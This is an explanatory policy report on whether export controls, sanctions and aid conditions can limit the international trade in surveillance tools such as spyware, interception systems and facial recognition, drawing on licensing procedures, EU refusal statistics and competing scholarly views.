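# Can Export Controls and Aid Conditions Curb the Spread of AI Surveillance Systems?

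## Surveillance systems, export controls and aid conditions explained

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments created them mainly to keep adversaries from getting weapons and the means to make them. For about half a century, governments have also used them, on and off, to restrict tools of repression. According to *Export Controls and Human Rights*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, the first human rights controls followed a public outcry in 1974 over a US company that was considering selling voice recognition technology to the Soviet Union.

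Interest in export controls revived after the Arab Spring of 2011, when reporters found Western surveillance equipment in the hands of governments accused of serious abuses. France and the United Kingdom then led the negotiations that put some of this equipment on an international control list. Governments that give development aid can also make the money depend on what the recipient does.

Whether export controls and aid conditions work depends on which of four outcomes is measured: a rule adopted, a supplier changed, a capability lost, or a government behaving differently. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A state may adopt a rule and never enforce it. A customer dropped by one supplier may find another. A government may lose a surveillance tool and go on jailing the same people by older methods.

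### What governments buy

A familiar example is facial recognition on street cameras, which uses software to compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. A neural network trained on a very large set of photographs turns each face into a string of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar strings. The software reports a match when the difference between two strings is below a threshold set by the operator. A looser threshold identifies more of the people on the list but also wrongly flags more passers-by. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) has case studies from Brazil, the United Kingdom, and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and separately discusses facial recognition at protests. This kind of surveillance is overt, meaning that it does not depend on secrecy, and the cameras are in plain sight.

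Most of the other surveillance systems that governments buy are covert. Deep packet inspection examines the content of internet traffic as it crosses a network, whereas ordinary routing equipment needs only the address. Network operators can use it to stop malicious software or prioritise video calls, and security services can use it to block a website or record who visited. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites the case of Amesys, a French company that was sued over the internet monitoring system it had supplied to Libya.

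Most states require telephone operators to be able to hand over a customer's calls and messages on demand. An interception system inside the telephone network sends them to a monitoring centre on the government's side, which stores and analyses them. Democracies use the same systems under warrants. Bloomberg reported in 2011 that torture in Bahrain had become routine with the help of technology from Nokia Siemens.

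Phone forensics tools bypass the lock on a phone that the police already hold and copy its contents. In 2021 The Intercept traced such tools, made by the Swedish company MSAB, to Myanmar. Spyware lets its operator break into a phone remotely by exploiting a flaw in its software, then read messages, track the owner's movements or switch on the microphone. Encrypted messaging has made spyware attractive, because an intercepted message is of little use if only the sender's and recipient's phones can decode it. The best-known spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Investigators found it on phones in Armenia during an armed conflict.

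Strictly speaking, an AI surveillance system uses machine learning to identify, track or sort people. This definition best fits overt tools, such as camera networks and software that sorts millions of public social media posts. Without a trained model, staff would have to watch the video and read the posts themselves. Covert collection relies mostly on conventional engineering. Spyware exploits a security flaw, and forensic kits bypass a device's lock. Machine learning becomes useful afterwards, when an agency has more recordings than its staff can review and wants software to transcribe, translate or rank them.

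Governments wrote most of the rules for covert surveillance tools. EU law defines the surveillance items it controls as those designed for covert use, and SIPRI finds it hard to see how software that uses publicly visible cameras would qualify. As a result, much of the evidence on the effects of controls comes from spyware and network equipment, and applying it to facial recognition requires some care.

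Few governments can make the covert tools entirely by themselves, and even well-resourced ones buy some from private companies. Bromley and Maletta counted 188 manufacturers in 31 states, with 65 per cent of the manufacturers in seven: China, Germany, Israel, Italy, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The count leaves out facial recognition and probably misses companies in China and Russia, where sources are thinner. This concentration makes export controls appealing because a handful of licensing offices could, in principle, control most sellers' access to most buyers.

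### How an export licence works

A British company that wants to sell a phone interception system to a foreign interior ministry first checks whether the product is on the control list. If it is, the company applies to the Export Control Joint Unit, which combines staff from the business, foreign and defence ministries. *Standard individual export licences (SIELs)*, the UK government's guidance, requires the application to state the model, quantity and value of the goods, who will receive them, who will use them and for what purpose. The company attaches a technical specification and an undertaking signed by the end-user. If the customer is a government, a purchase order or contract may replace the undertaking.

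Technical staff check whether the product matches the list entry, and then the advisers comment. The Foreign Office looks at the human rights record of the destination and the user, drawing on embassies, campaign groups and the press. The Ministry of Defence considers the danger to British and allied forces, and the National Cyber Security Centre advises on sensitive communications technology. The advisers work from eight published criteria. Under the second, the government must refuse a licence if it finds a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods for internal repression, which includes torture and arbitrary detention. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet. The business secretary decides, and a company can appeal a refusal. A licence for a permanent export normally lasts two years, or until the company has shipped the quantity it named.

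Most applicants get their licence. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that in 2025 the Unit issued 10,414 standard individual export licences, refused 501, and told another 2,865 applicants that they didn't need one. Including two smaller types of standard licence, it refused 508. Officials cited the risk of diversion to an undesirable user or use in 437 of those refusals, and the repression and humanitarian law criterion in 35. A refusal can rest on several grounds. These totals cover everything from military equipment to machine tools, so they are a poor guide to surveillance exports in particular, but they suggest that human rights are rarely the stated reason for stopping a sale.

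The American procedure is similar. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, runs it. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State each make their own recommendation, and a dispute procedure applies when they disagree. The Bureau can check on a foreign buyer before it issues a licence and again after the goods have arrived. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, reports complaints from the other departments that the Bureau had removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. The Bureau answered that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

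### Lists, catch-alls and sanctions

An export control list describes products by their technical features, and any product that fits a description needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. The most relevant lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decides by consensus which arms and dual-use items to control. Dual-use items have both civilian and military or security uses. Members tell one another about licences they have refused to buyers outside the group, but each state makes its own licensing decisions. A forensic kit that falls just short of the technical description can be exported without a licence.

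Catch-all controls apply to an unlisted item when its likely use is harmful. Article 5 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, the law that governs such exports from member states, contains one for surveillance. The licensing authority can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. An exporter that learns from its own enquiries that the customer intends repression must notify the authority. The control therefore depends a good deal on how carefully companies check their customers. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024), a law firm's advice to exporters, mentions one easily spotted warning sign, marketing material that stresses what the product can do covertly.

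The US Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. It began in 1997 as a list of foreign bodies that might pass goods to nuclear, chemical or missile programmes, and the grounds for listing now include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explain, a listed organisation needs a licence to receive the specified US-controlled goods or technology, and the usual policy is to presume that the licence will be refused. Under the rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee of several departments adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them.

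The Bureau can use this list to name those who take part in repression, as it did when it added eight entities in Russia, China and Myanmar for facilitating human rights violations, a rule summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It can also name suppliers of surveillance tools, as it did with NSO Group in 2021. The list does not stop a spyware company from selling to any government, but the company loses access to American components, software and technology. It also loses some respectability, because the Bureau tells US companies to treat any transaction with a listed organisation as a warning sign.

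Through financial sanctions, the US Treasury can freeze the assets of a named person or company and forbid Americans to deal with them, as it did in 2024 with people and companies connected to the spyware maker Intellexa. The Entity List by itself does not prohibit bank transfers. The term "sanctions" can be confusing because the EU also uses it for restrictions on goods, including its bans on sending monitoring equipment to Iran, Belarus and Myanmar, and Europeans would call some American export controls sanctions.

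### Three ways to attach a condition to aid

Aid conditionality means making aid depend on what the recipient government does. A donor might attach conditions, for example, if it worries about a recipient state's plan for a city-wide facial recognition network.

A donor can agree to fund a government once it passes a privacy law and puts its surveillance network under judicial supervision. Or the donor can skip bargaining and give only to states that already meet some standard on civil liberties, hoping that others will reform in order to qualify. It can also keep paying and threaten to suspend the aid if the police use the cameras to monitor demonstrators.

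These conditions can fail in different ways. A bargain may produce a law that nobody applies. A donor that selects well-behaved governments will see good behaviour among its recipients whether or not the aid caused it. A threat works only if the donor is prepared to carry it out and the government needs the aid more than it wants the surveillance. Unlike an export control, none of these conditions takes equipment away, so they can work only by changing what the buyer thinks is worth doing.

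### From a rule to a change in behaviour

For export controls the path is longer, and each step has to hold before the next one can matter.

| Step | Evidence that it held | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the item | The product matches a list entry, or officials invoke a catch-all control | A slightly altered product may fall outside the description |
| The authorities enforce the rule | Refusals, inspections, seizures, prosecutions | Few refusals can mean lax officials or cautious exporters |
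| The supplier changes | Ended contracts, withdrawn technical support, lost revenue | The same people may carry on under another company name or from another country |
| The buyer has no equal replacement | Procurement records or network measurements that show a lasting gap | The new supplier's contract may be secret |
| The buyer behaves differently | Fewer hacked phones, blocked websites or arrests based on surveillance | Behaviour may have changed for other reasons |

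The risk of failure compounds with each step. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. The 80 per cent figure is made up, and too high for some steps, but the compounding explains how there can be real successes at the top of the table and very little at the bottom.

The early steps leave records, but these need careful reading. A licence permits an export but doesn't show that it happened. The value on a British licence is what the exporter expected to ship, and the goods may never have left. British authorities seized strategic goods 172 times in 2025 and recorded no convictions. The part of the US Bureau of Industry and Security that reviews licence applications had 217 funded posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while its work on China and Russia grew.

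At later stages, the buyer is responsible for the paperwork. Sceptics worry most about supplier substitution, in which another supplier, foreign or domestic, replaces the one that was lost. CSIS argues that controls on AI surveillance assume nobody else sells similar systems, but Chinese companies such as Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua do. The replacement may still be worse than the original. A government that has to switch to a clumsier or more expensive system has lost something, and counting only whether governments have spyware will miss that loss.

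The last step is the hardest to establish because it requires a counterfactual, an account of what the buyer would have done anyway. If a government loses its inspection equipment in March and blocks half as many websites over the following year, the loss may have caused the drop, or the government may have been blocking more sites earlier because of an election. Finding out would require observing the same government over the same year with the equipment still running.

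Export controls and aid suspensions also do not fall on governments at random. Officials refuse licences to the worst abusers, and donors tend to cut aid when the situation is already getting worse, so a simple comparison will find more repression where there was more outside pressure, even if the pressure helped. Secrecy makes the effects harder to measure, because researchers find spyware only on the phones they get to examine. A fall in known infections can therefore mean fewer infections, better concealment or less searching. Deterrence may be the hardest effect to detect, since refusal records do not include exporters who read the criteria and never apply.

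Researchers can partly estimate the effect of a cut-off by comparing similar governments, only one of which lost its supplier, or by looking for an abrupt change just afterwards that did not also happen in neighbouring countries. For that they need to know when the system stopped working, which buyers seldom announce. Official assessments face the same difficulty, because they too depend on an estimate, stated or not, of what would have happened without the controls. US law requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to describe the effect of its controls every year, and in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* officials credit them with "a positive impact" on national security and foreign policy.

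## Three views on whether outside pressure works

American officials say their export controls have had a positive effect, but people who study the surveillance trade disagree about whether such pressure can work. Some think restrictions work when governments apply them seriously. Sceptics think restrictions mostly send buyers to other sellers. Others think lasting change has to come from the buyer's side, through aid, domestic law or a more attractive alternative.

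Few scholars in this debate hold just one of these positions. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, looks mainly at why governments buy surveillance systems, but she also calls export controls valuable. Some of the best evidence that controls redirect the trade comes from authors who want more controls. Considering the positions separately is still useful because each has its own premises, which could be false.

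### Restriction works when governments apply it seriously

The case for restriction starts from the premise that a government that relies on private companies for its covert tools should be harmed by losing a supplier. Bromley and Maletta counted manufacturers to find out how much of the supply export controls could reach. They found 188, about two-thirds of them in seven states. They took candidates from earlier surveys of the industry and read the companies' websites and brochures. They included a company only if it advertised one of seven kinds of covert tool, or if two independent sources said that it made one. They assigned each company to the state with its main production site, because that state's export law is the most likely to apply. Spyware comes from fewer states than covert tools as a whole. Its 43 manufacturers are spread across 18 states, with 25 of them in Israel, Italy and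 India.

Supporters of restriction add that most of these companies are based in states that have promised to control them. At least 64 states, where 95 per cent of the manufacturers are based, apply the Wassenaar dual-use list. A smaller group of 43 states, where 68 per cent of the manufacturers are based, has also promised to use export controls against transfers that might enable human rights violations. Some made this promise through EU membership. Others signed an American-led code of conduct on export controls, an American-led joint statement on spyware, or the code of practice of the Pall Mall Process, a Franco-British initiative on commercial hacking tools.

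Both percentages overstate the case a little. The 95 per cent leaves out only the ten companies in China. It includes 11 manufacturers in Russia, a Wassenaar member that nobody expects to refuse a licence on human rights grounds. For spyware alone, the 68 per cent falls to 47, because only 20 of the 43 spyware manufacturers in SIPRI's country figures are in states that made the human rights promise. Most of the others are in Israel and India. A count of companies also gives a tiny firm the same weight as NSO Group, so it is a poor guide to market share. The codes and the joint statement are voluntary, which is one reason Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, wants states to work towards binding rules.

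Supporters of export controls blame failures on the governments that apply them. Human Rights Watch (2020) and seven other groups wrote to the EU that gaps in its rules had let abusive governments buy European surveillance systems, and asked the member states holding up stronger rules to drop their opposition. The EU adopted the new regulation in 2021, but Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that it is too weak and that the European Commission has weakened it further. Licensing authorities must consider the destination's human rights record, but they can still approve a sale if that record is terrible. The Commission's 2024 reporting guidelines leave out so much that outsiders can't tell which tool went to which country.

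Human Rights Watch had to send freedom of information requests to all 27 member states to learn more, and the answers included licences for interception systems bound for Azerbaijan and Rwanda. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Commission replied that member states alone decide on licences, and that it had limited the detail in its figures because so few companies export these items that more might identify them. This defence of secrecy is debatable, but it supports the premise that there are few suppliers.

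Campaigners' proposed remedies follow from this diagnosis. Human Rights Watch wants authorities to withhold licences when warning signs appear, and to publish the exporter, the end-user, the value and the reasons for each decision. In 2024, the digital rights group Access Now and others asked the US government to publish more about its dual-use exports. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, also supports stronger controls in Brody's *How Stronger Export Controls Can Better Protect Human Rights*.

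Publication alone may not be enough, because some licensing offices doubt that they can do the job. In *Whose Politics?*, Wagner (2021) reports that officials from export control agencies, and from the ministries and intelligence services that support them, repeatedly told him they did not consider themselves competent to assess human rights abroad and did not expect to get the resources to learn. Exporters describe their products and customers in whatever way will get the licence, and both they and the licensing offices are in a hurry. Wagner still concludes that controls are an important tool, and he recommends publishing the applications and auditing their claims. Britain already asks its Foreign Office about each destination, so the lack of expertise is a fault in how some countries organise licensing and need not be permanent.

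Restrictions can also do some good even when a government does not refuse a licence. Bromley and Maletta point out that licence applications leave a record of who sells what to whom, that a licence can limit how the customer uses the product, and that companies that export without one can be prosecuted. They write that US blacklisting and sanctions are widely believed to have hurt the companies they targeted. They think the effect was greater because the US government also limited its own agencies' purchases of spyware and denied visas to people involved in its misuse.

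The word "seriously" is a weakness in this position, because if every failure counts as a failure of will, no failure can count against the policy. To be testable, the view has to predict that where governments refuse, inspect and prosecute, suppliers can't escape by moving and customers are left with a lasting gap in capability. Bromley and Maletta concede that companies can move to states without the controls, as the German spyware maker FinFisher reportedly did, but add that others in the same field stayed and tried to comply.

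### The argument from complicity

One argument for restriction is that a state should not contribute to abuse, whatever other states do. This argument would stand even if every refused customer bought the same product elsewhere. If a government knows that a police force tortures detainees and still licenses the sale of a phone-hacking tool to it, the government contributes to what the force does with the tool and shares responsibility for it, even if a rival seller would have taken the order. Most people accept this about individuals. They would blame a chemist who sold poison to a man who had announced a murder, even if another chemist nearby would have sold it to him.

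Human rights organisations usually argue from legal duty. Human Rights Watch maintains that states are obliged to regulate surveillance exports and to check that the regulation prevents harm, and that companies have their own responsibility not to make abuses easier. Prosecutors have tried to hold suppliers criminally liable. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives of Amesys, the company that had supplied Libya's internet monitoring system, for complicity in acts of torture in Libya and Egypt. They deny the charges, and the cases were still open as of May 2026.

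The wording of licensing criteria matters because surveillance equipment seldom injures people directly, but is used to locate people who are then arrested. In April 2025, EU governments amended their common criteria so that a licence should be refused if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item to "facilitate" internal repression. The older text covered only the use of an item to commit it. Bromley and Maletta expect the change to make refusals easier to defend in court, since officials would no longer need to show as direct a link between the product and the violation.

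This argument requires only the first two of the four outcomes, that the government adopts a rule and that its own companies stop supplying. It doesn't depend on the victims being better off. European technical standards for telephone interception keep the police system from connecting directly to the public network. Russian standards lack such safeguards, and experts generally regard them as more open to abuse. A ministry that loses its European supplier and buys Russian equipment could therefore end up with a system that is easier to misuse. Refusing the sale would still avoid complicity, but its effect on the people under surveillance would depend on what the ministry bought instead.

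The argument is also hard to reconcile with licensing, which approves some sales and stops others. Many campaigners and human rights experts want governments to ban the spyware trade outright, and Bromley and Maletta acknowledge that controls risk making it look respectable. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw controls as an advantage, because its government might then give it more political and economic support.

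### Restriction mostly redirects the trade

Sceptics start with how much governments want these tools. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies, bought spyware or phone forensics tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Such buyers accept the risk of scandal, and when one seller gets into trouble, others have every financial reason to take its place. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, writing in the Taipei Times, report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years when they face unrest. Governments worried about unrest won't readily give up on buying these tools.

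The sceptics also argue that a competitive seller operates outside the Western system. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), writing for the Brookings Institution, call China arguably the leading exporter of comprehensive AI surveillance systems. Greitens found that Chinese policing platforms were in at least 80 countries by 2019. Huawei claimed to serve more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions, though Greitens notes that the company had reason to exaggerate.

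This is consistent with SIPRI's map, in which China has only ten of the 188 manufacturers, because SIPRI left out facial recognition and other overt surveillance. Supply of the covert tools that SIPRI counted is concentrated in states with export controls. That is much less true of camera networks, so CSIS's objection that Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua can replace a Western seller applies fully to them.

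Even for covert tools, the replacement supplier need not be a large company. Feldstein and Kot describe a second tier of small spyware firms, brokers who sell security flaws, and hackers for hire. Some of them build on software that anyone can download, which export licensing can do little to control. A hacking group in Pakistan that targeted officials and activists lightly modified XploitSPY, a free program it took from the public code-sharing site GitHub. An Italian company built its Dark Eagle spyware by repackaging another openly available program.

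The last premise is that if determined buyers get their tools anyway, the burden of Western controls falls on the people who obey them. The best-documented complaint comes from security researchers. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry aimed at spyware. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to avoid a device's monitoring tools, or to defeat its protections, in order to extract or change data or take control. The entry requires a licence for systems that generate, command or deliver such software.

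The export-control definitions describe spyware well, but they also describe much of what security professionals do. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to find weak points in its network by attacking it, which requires tools that get past its defences. In vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who discovers a flaw reports it to the software's maker, sometimes with working code that proves the flaw is real. If the maker is in another country, sending the code could count as an export, and waiting for a licence would leave every user of the software exposed. The computer scientist Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued in 2014 that the definitions put security research and defence at risk, and they proposed a way to repair them.

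In 2017, Wassenaar members answered part of the complaint by adding notes that exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. A researcher can now report a flaw abroad, or help a foreign victim of an attack, without falling under the entry. The notes do not expressly exempt penetration testing tools, or flaws and the code that exploits them. Bromley and Maletta see signs that some governments use the entry to regulate the more advanced products of this kind. There is a case for doing so, because attackers can repurpose some testing tools and use some exploits to take over phones. The United States has a separate exception that lets exporters send items for legitimate security work to most destinations without a licence.

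So the researchers got relief for reporting and repairing flaws, while the trade in attack tools stayed partly controlled. The episode is stronger evidence against careless drafting than against controls themselves, although the correction took four years. Digitale Gesellschaft (2014), a German digital rights group whose report favoured updating export controls, had already warned that broad rules could do more harm than good. It cited the American attempt to treat encryption as a munition, which industry and researchers spent years in the 1990s trying to undo.

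Companies have made a similar case about their own business. When the European Commission proposed in 2016 to extend controls to biometric tools, industry and some member states resisted, and most governments still refuse to control overt surveillance for fear of disrupting legitimate trade in cybersecurity products. An Israeli vendor quoted by Wagner complained that competitors were setting up in countries with weak regulation, repeatedly changing company names, and splitting research, sales and installation among separate firms. A surveillance vendor may not be a reliable source, but the complaint points to a real problem, since a control that only scrupulous firms obey shifts business to the others.

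Yet the scholars whose findings help the sceptics most do not share their conclusion. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman call for tighter regulation of the trade in AI. Feldstein and Kot would count it as a gain if Egypt or the United Arab Emirates had to make do with spyware from minor suppliers, because it is far less capable than NSO Group's best products. The existence of alternative sellers is therefore not enough to show that outside pressure fails.

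### Change comes through the buyer

Greitens asks what buyers want these systems for, a question that the argument about sellers tends to skip. Her team searched company, government and media reports in four languages for Chinese policing platforms. They counted only projects that combined sources such as video, licence plates and criminal records in software that served a command centre. She found that countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt such platforms, which fits the usual account of Beijing pushing its technology abroad. Countries with high crime rates were also more likely to adopt them. The level of democracy made little difference, and the adopters included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

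Mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety often make the initial decision to adopt a surveillance system. They want less crime, more tourists and more investment, and they may want results before the next election. Chinese companies offer closed, ready-made systems that a city can get running quickly. A warning from Washington about Chinese strategy doesn't help a mayor reduce murders. And a Western licensing office has little control over a Chinese company's sale to a city in Latin America, unless the product depends on American components. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem and the Global Spread of Its Tools* (2022) likewise describes an interplay between local ambitions and Chinese promotion, neither of which fully determines what a country adopts.

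The Philippines illustrates both the demand for surveillance systems and a possible source of leverage. During a visit by Xi Jinping in November 2018, the government agreed to a 12,000-camera network with Huawei and a Chinese construction company. Under the plan, crime was to fall by 15 per cent and police were to respond a quarter faster. A Chinese state bank was to lend 19.11 billion pesos of the total cost of 20.31 billion (about $400 million). Philippine legislators objected that the project might break the country's cybersecurity rules and endanger privacy. The interior secretary replied that Filipinos would manage the project and all the data. In Malta, after citizens objected to facial recognition, the director of a Huawei project gave a similar assurance that the data would stay in the country.

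Local opposition secured promises about both governments' projects without an export control. The promises concerned foreign access to the data, so they would not stop a Philippine police officer from using the cameras to follow a Philippine journalist. Measured against the four outcomes, they amount at most to a rule adopted, with no sign of a lost capability or changed behaviour.

Greitens recommends several ways to influence demand. American aid programmes could help weak or backsliding democracies write legal safeguards for these systems. The United States could also offer "compelling alternatives", talk less about China, and contest technical standards, where Chinese companies were well ahead. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that they had made the only submissions on surveillance technology to the UN's telecommunications agency since 2016, and that the agency had approved half.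 In Brookings' *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, Peterson and Hoffman recommend, among other measures, a larger role for civil society groups, which could discuss the advantages and dangers of police AI with the communities it will affect.

None of this is aid conditionality, because helping a willing legislature draft a privacy law is different from threatening to cut off a government that doesn't want one. Even a credible threat to a government that needs the money loses force if another lender will step in. The Philippine loan illustrates the problem, because the seller's own government was willing to finance almost the whole system. Competition for the buyer's loyalty also extends to police and security agreements. A paper Greitens co-wrote in 2026 counts at least 205 that China has signed with more than 74 countries since 2006, according to the Strauss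 Center at the University of Texas, where she directs a programme on Asia.

The link with crime also deserves some caution. Officials have good reason to cite murder rates and not mention opposition rallies, and a system bought to fight crime can also be used to monitor the opposition. Greitens makes the same point, and described rigorous evidence on the effects of these platforms outside China as "thin to nonexistent". If independent evaluations found that the platforms do little to reduce crime, publishing the results might discourage mayors who sincerely want to reduce it, and would cost less than any sanction. It would not deter a government that wanted the cameras to watch its critics.

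Feldstein and Kot also examine demand but reach nearly the opposite recommendation. They think most governments that deploy spyware are unlikely to change their behaviour, apart from a few liberal democracies under public pressure, so they consider limits on supply the most realistic way to curb abuse. They disagree with Greitens less than it seems, because they study different products and buyers. A city camera platform goes through budgets and public debate, which gives courts, legislators and voters a chance to challenge it. A security service buys spyware in secret, and in an autocracy nobody may be able to object. Efforts to influence buyers look most promising for overt surveillance in countries with functioning institutions, and least promising for covert surveillance in countries without them.

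### Where the three views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for restriction depends on control lists covering the tools that governments misuse, and on licensing offices refusing sales when the risk is plain. If offices that examine human rights closely approve about as many doubtful exports as offices that don't, weak application of the rules is not a good explanation for poor results. For facial recognition, the problem comes before licensing, because most states do not yet control its export at all. In July 2024, the United States proposed requiring licences for certain systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning.

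Companies under pressure may close, comply or move. Supporters and sceptics can both cite a famous firm's troubles as evidence for their view, so better evidence comes from what happened to its engineers, product and customers over the next few years.

These views differ mainly on substitution. The sceptical view holds only if replacements arrive quickly and work about as well, while the case for restriction can hold even if replacements are late, expensive or crude. Ease of substitution may well depend on the product. A city can choose among several sellers of camera networks, but few companies can break into an up-to-date phone without its owner clicking on anything.

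Even if controls left a lasting gap in a government's surveillance equipment, people might not be safer, because the police could return to older methods. The argument that supplier countries should avoid complicity in repression holds either way. But those who promise that controls will protect journalists and dissidents need evidence that repression fell.

The hardest question for those who favor putting pressure on the buyer is whether aid conditions are strong enough to change how a government treats its critics. General studies of aid and human rights address this more directly than studies of surveillance do. To support this approach, they would have to show that recipients changed their conduct even when another lender was available.

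## What export licensing covers and what it lets through

An exporter needs a licence only if the law covers the product, so the case for restriction depends first on what the control lists contain. Before 2012, the Wassenaar dual-use list had no entries specifically for surveillance. Some telephone interception systems needed a licence anyway because they used strong encryption, which the list had covered for years. Between 2012 and 2019, members added five categories.

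| Year added | Category | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mobile telecommunications interception or jamming equipment | Devices that imitate a phone mast (IMSI catchers) or a Wi-Fi hotspot to collect data from nearby phones, and some deep packet inspection tools |
| 2013 | Internet Protocol network surveillance systems | Equipment that analyses internet traffic, indexes it by name, email address or phone number, and maps who knows whom |
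| 2013 | Systems that generate, command or deliver intrusion software | Spyware |
| 2019 | Communications monitoring software | Programs with which police search the data that phone companies hand over |
| 2019 | Digital forensics or investigative tools | Kits that get past a device's lock and extract its raw data |

All five tools give access to communications or to the contents of a device. Bromley and Maletta think "single-use" would be a better name than "dual-use", since only police and intelligence agencies are meant to have them. Even some covert tools, such as data retention systems, have no entry of their own. Phone companies use these systems to store call records in case the police ask for them later, and Germany and Spain do control them under national law.

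All 42 members, including Russia and Ukraine, would have to agree to a sixth category, and agreement on new technologies has reportedly become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In September 2025, the European Commission worked around this problem for the first time by adding items to the EU list that the multilateral groups had not agreed to control. It could do the same for surveillance tools.

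### Facial recognition is not on the list

Neither facial recognition nor software that analyses social media posts fits any of the five descriptions. The EU came closest to changing this in July 2016, when a draft of the Commission's new export rules included controls on biometric tools, which identify people by physical features such as the face. Industry and some governments resisted these controls, and the formal proposal that September left them out. The regulation the EU adopted in May 2021 has no biometric category either. The regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as one "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by taking data from information and telecommunication systems.

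The July 2024 US proposal to control exports of facial recognition systems that scan crowds is narrower and would not cover software that unlocks a phone or an office door. Bromley and Maletta still described it as a proposal fourteen months later, and a proposal doesn't require exporters to apply for a licence. Since 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has also been able to consider human rights when it reviews a licence application for any item, but this helps only if the item needs a licence.

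Most governments do even less, so a company can usually sell a city a facial recognition network without asking its own government for permission, unless the customer is under sanctions or on a blacklist.

### The catch-all control and the word "covert"

A member state can use Article 5, the EU's catch-all control, to require licences for unlisted surveillance items in general, as well as for individual sales. Member states can also agree to impose a general requirement together.

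None of these powers has been used much. Bromley and Maletta knew of no report that an authority had notified an exporter, or that an exporter had come forward. Authorities do not normally announce such notices, so some may have gone unreported. By October 2024, five member states had introduced national requirements, but the collective procedure had not been used.

The numbers may be low partly because Article 5 does not require a company to investigate its customer, and a company that tells the authorities what it knows could lose the sale. In a leaflet quoted by Human Rights Watch, the German licensing office tries to address this by warning that "passivity does not protect", so a company that deliberately ignores obvious signs may count as aware of them.

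It is unclear whether Article 5 could ever stop a facial recognition sale. The Commission's guidelines of October 2024 name facial and emotion recognition, location trackers and video surveillance among the unlisted products that may call for vigilance. But guidelines can't widen the law, which covers only items specially designed for covert use. A vendor of street cameras can argue that they are in plain view. That argument would be harder to make for software that searches months of stored footage for one person without that person's knowledge, but a court would still have to accept that its designers specially intended it for covert use.

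Swedish officials have applied the same test to phone forensics, which is on the Wassenaar list. When Human Rights Watch asked why Sweden's figures omitted exports by MSAB, the company whose tools turned up in Myanmar, the Swedish licensing authority replied that tools not specially designed for covert surveillance fall outside the definition of cyber-surveillance items. This makes some sense, because the owner of a seized phone generally knows that the police have it. Still, it is odd that Sweden did not have to report MSAB's exports to India, which appear in trade data every year from 2023, to Brussels as surveillance exports. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used the products against dissidents.

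EU statistics suggest that Sweden is typical. Although the control category looks complete on paper and at least 15 companies in the EU make forensic tools, member states reported only two applications to export them in 2021 and 2022 combined. Another possible explanation, from Bromley and Maletta, is that the products fall short of the technical thresholds in the Wassenaar entry.

### Licences and refusals from 2015 to 2024

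Products that do need a licence usually get one. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives figures for 2022, and its 2026 report of the same title gives them for 2023 and 2024. The earlier figures in the table come from Bromley and Maletta, who collected them from older Commission reports. The last column shows refusals as a share of all decisions (licences plus refusals).

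| Year | Applications | Licences | Refusals | Refusals as share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 115 | – | – |
| 2016 | – | 139 | 17 | 11% |
| 2017 | – | 192 | 34 | 15% |
| 2018 | – | 160 | – | – |
| 2019 | – | 44 | 81 | 65% |
| 2020 | – | 37 | 32 | 46% |
| 2021 | – | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 288 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
| 2023 | – | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 320 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

At face value, licensing became much looser. The licensing offices refused nearly twice as many surveillance exports as they approved in 2019, but approved more than 22 for each one they refused in 2024.

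Part of the change may come from how the Commission counts. It adopted a new method for the 2022 figures and warned that they are difficult to compare with earlier years. The two categories that Wassenaar members added in 2019 don't appear in the figures until 2021. The United Kingdom, home to 18 manufacturers, left the EU system at the start of 2021, so any licences it had been reporting dropped out of the totals. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied surveillance data for 2022.

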